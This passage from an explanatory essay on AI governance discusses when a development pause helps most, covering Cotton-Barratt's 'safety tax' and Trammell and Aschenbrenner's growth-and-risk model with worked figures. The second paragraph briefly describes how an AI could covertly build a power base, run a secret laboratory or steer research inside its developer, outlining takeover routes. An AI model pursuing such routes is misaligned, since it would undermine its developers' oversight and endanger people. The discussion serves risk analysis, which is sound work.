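### Where the safety tax peaks

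Another way to find the best time for delay is to ask when safety takes the most extra work. Cotton-Barratt expects this extra work, or "safety tax", to be low for early AGI, highest for mildly to moderately superintelligent AI, and lower again for AI far beyond that.

An AI about as clever as a person has few ways to threaten humanity. It would struggle to build a power base or to run a secret laboratory with enough computing power to compete. It could try to steer research from inside the company that made it, but the company has more power and can look for this. A moderately superintelligent AI would be much harder to stop. By the time AI is far more capable than that, Cotton-Barratt expects people and their AI systems to have worked out general methods of alignment, so that safe designs require few extra resources.

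AI's research abilities are also likely to be most uneven in the middle period. AI might automate capabilities research before safety research, because a better benchmark score is easy to recognise and a safer design may not be. Cotton-Barratt admits that the unevenness could favour safety instead, and isn't very confident about where the peak is.

The last part of the argument is the weakest because it assumes that very capable AI will be good at hard questions that experiments can't settle, including what people would want if they understood their situation better. One reader put the chance that aligned superintelligence would be good enough at philosophy to avoid catastrophe, without special effort from its developers, at only 30–40%. If that estimate is right, the safety tax might never fall.

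Suppose each of three stages takes three months without precautions, and the safety tax is 10% at human level, 100% for moderate superintelligence and 20% after that. Developers would need 0.3, 3 and 0.6 extra months, or 3.9 in all. A government that divided this time equally would give each stage 1.3 months. It would waste a month in the first stage and leave the second, which is the most dangerous, 1.7 months short.

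However, state hazard would be high at moderate superintelligence, so rather than rush there and wait, developers would do better to get as much of the work done as they can with AI just below that level. *AI 2040* places its long pause at about this point. Political work has to begin earlier, since an agreement to accept a high safety tax may take longer to negotiate than the stage that requires it will last.

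### Growing through the danger

Some economists think that concern about extinction is a reason to speed technology up. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, start from the idea of a "time of perils", in which people have the technology to destroy themselves but not yet the means or the will to protect themselves. If the danger in any year depends only on how advanced technology is, the total danger from each level is

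*danger per year ÷ speed of progress through that level*

Suppose the dangerous levels carry a 2% risk of catastrophe a year and take 50 years to pass through. The total risk is then about 63%. Moving twice as fast would take 25 years and lower it to 39%. Stopping partway would be worst, because even a small yearly risk eventually leads to disaster if it never ends.

Economic growth could also make each level safer. As people get richer, they value an extra dollar less and their lives more, so they are willing to give up more consumption for safety. Risk could therefore rise and then fall as the economy grows, a pattern economists call a *Kuznets curve*. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples, skipping forward ten years raises the chance of long-term survival from about 65% to 66%. In a later version of the paper, from December 2025, they conclude that the growth rate with the lowest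 total risk "is typically positive and may easily be high".

The effect of speed is different if the danger comes from developing each new technology. In the simplest case, each step carries a fixed risk, so the total risk is the same whether people take the steps quickly or slowly. If taking several steps at once is more dangerous, faster progress can raise the total risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an AI "with unknown but immediate impact" as an example of a danger that comes from development. Their argument for speed is therefore weakest for superintelligence and strongest for dangers that already exist, such as nuclear weapons.

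It also assumes that all technologies speed up together. That would be false if AI advanced faster but alignment, medicine and diplomacy did not.

The peak risk ahead might be too high, which may give people who are still early on the curve a different reason to hesitate. Suppose the world today has a 0.01% chance of destroying itself each year, and building superintelligence would carry a 50% risk at any speed. Waiting a thousand years would then carry about a 10% risk of destruction. For humanity as a whole, the wait would be worthwhile if it reduced the danger of superintelligence from 50% to below about 45%. A permanent halt would still end in disaster eventually, but people could use a long, temporary delay to lower the peak risk.

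Others doubt that wealth would make people careful. In the discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one participant objected that countries build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, a fear that doesn't go away as they get richer. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds that people might lock in an AI's values before they recognise the danger, and their later willingness to pay for safety would then come too late. According to a *Summary* of philosopher David Thorstad's criticism, Aschenbrenner's original 2020 model linked risk to consumption, whereas the worst risks probably come from technology. The 2024 version links risk to technology directly, which its authors think answers this objection.

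Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a bad enough policy failure could reverse their result. They don't oppose strict rules for dangerous technologies, and they expect growth to help partly because it leads people to adopt such rules sooner. A moderate growth phase helps in this way only if the extra wealth arrives before superintelligence and governments spend some of it on safety. A takeoff that lasts a year or two would be over before most of that wealth existed.
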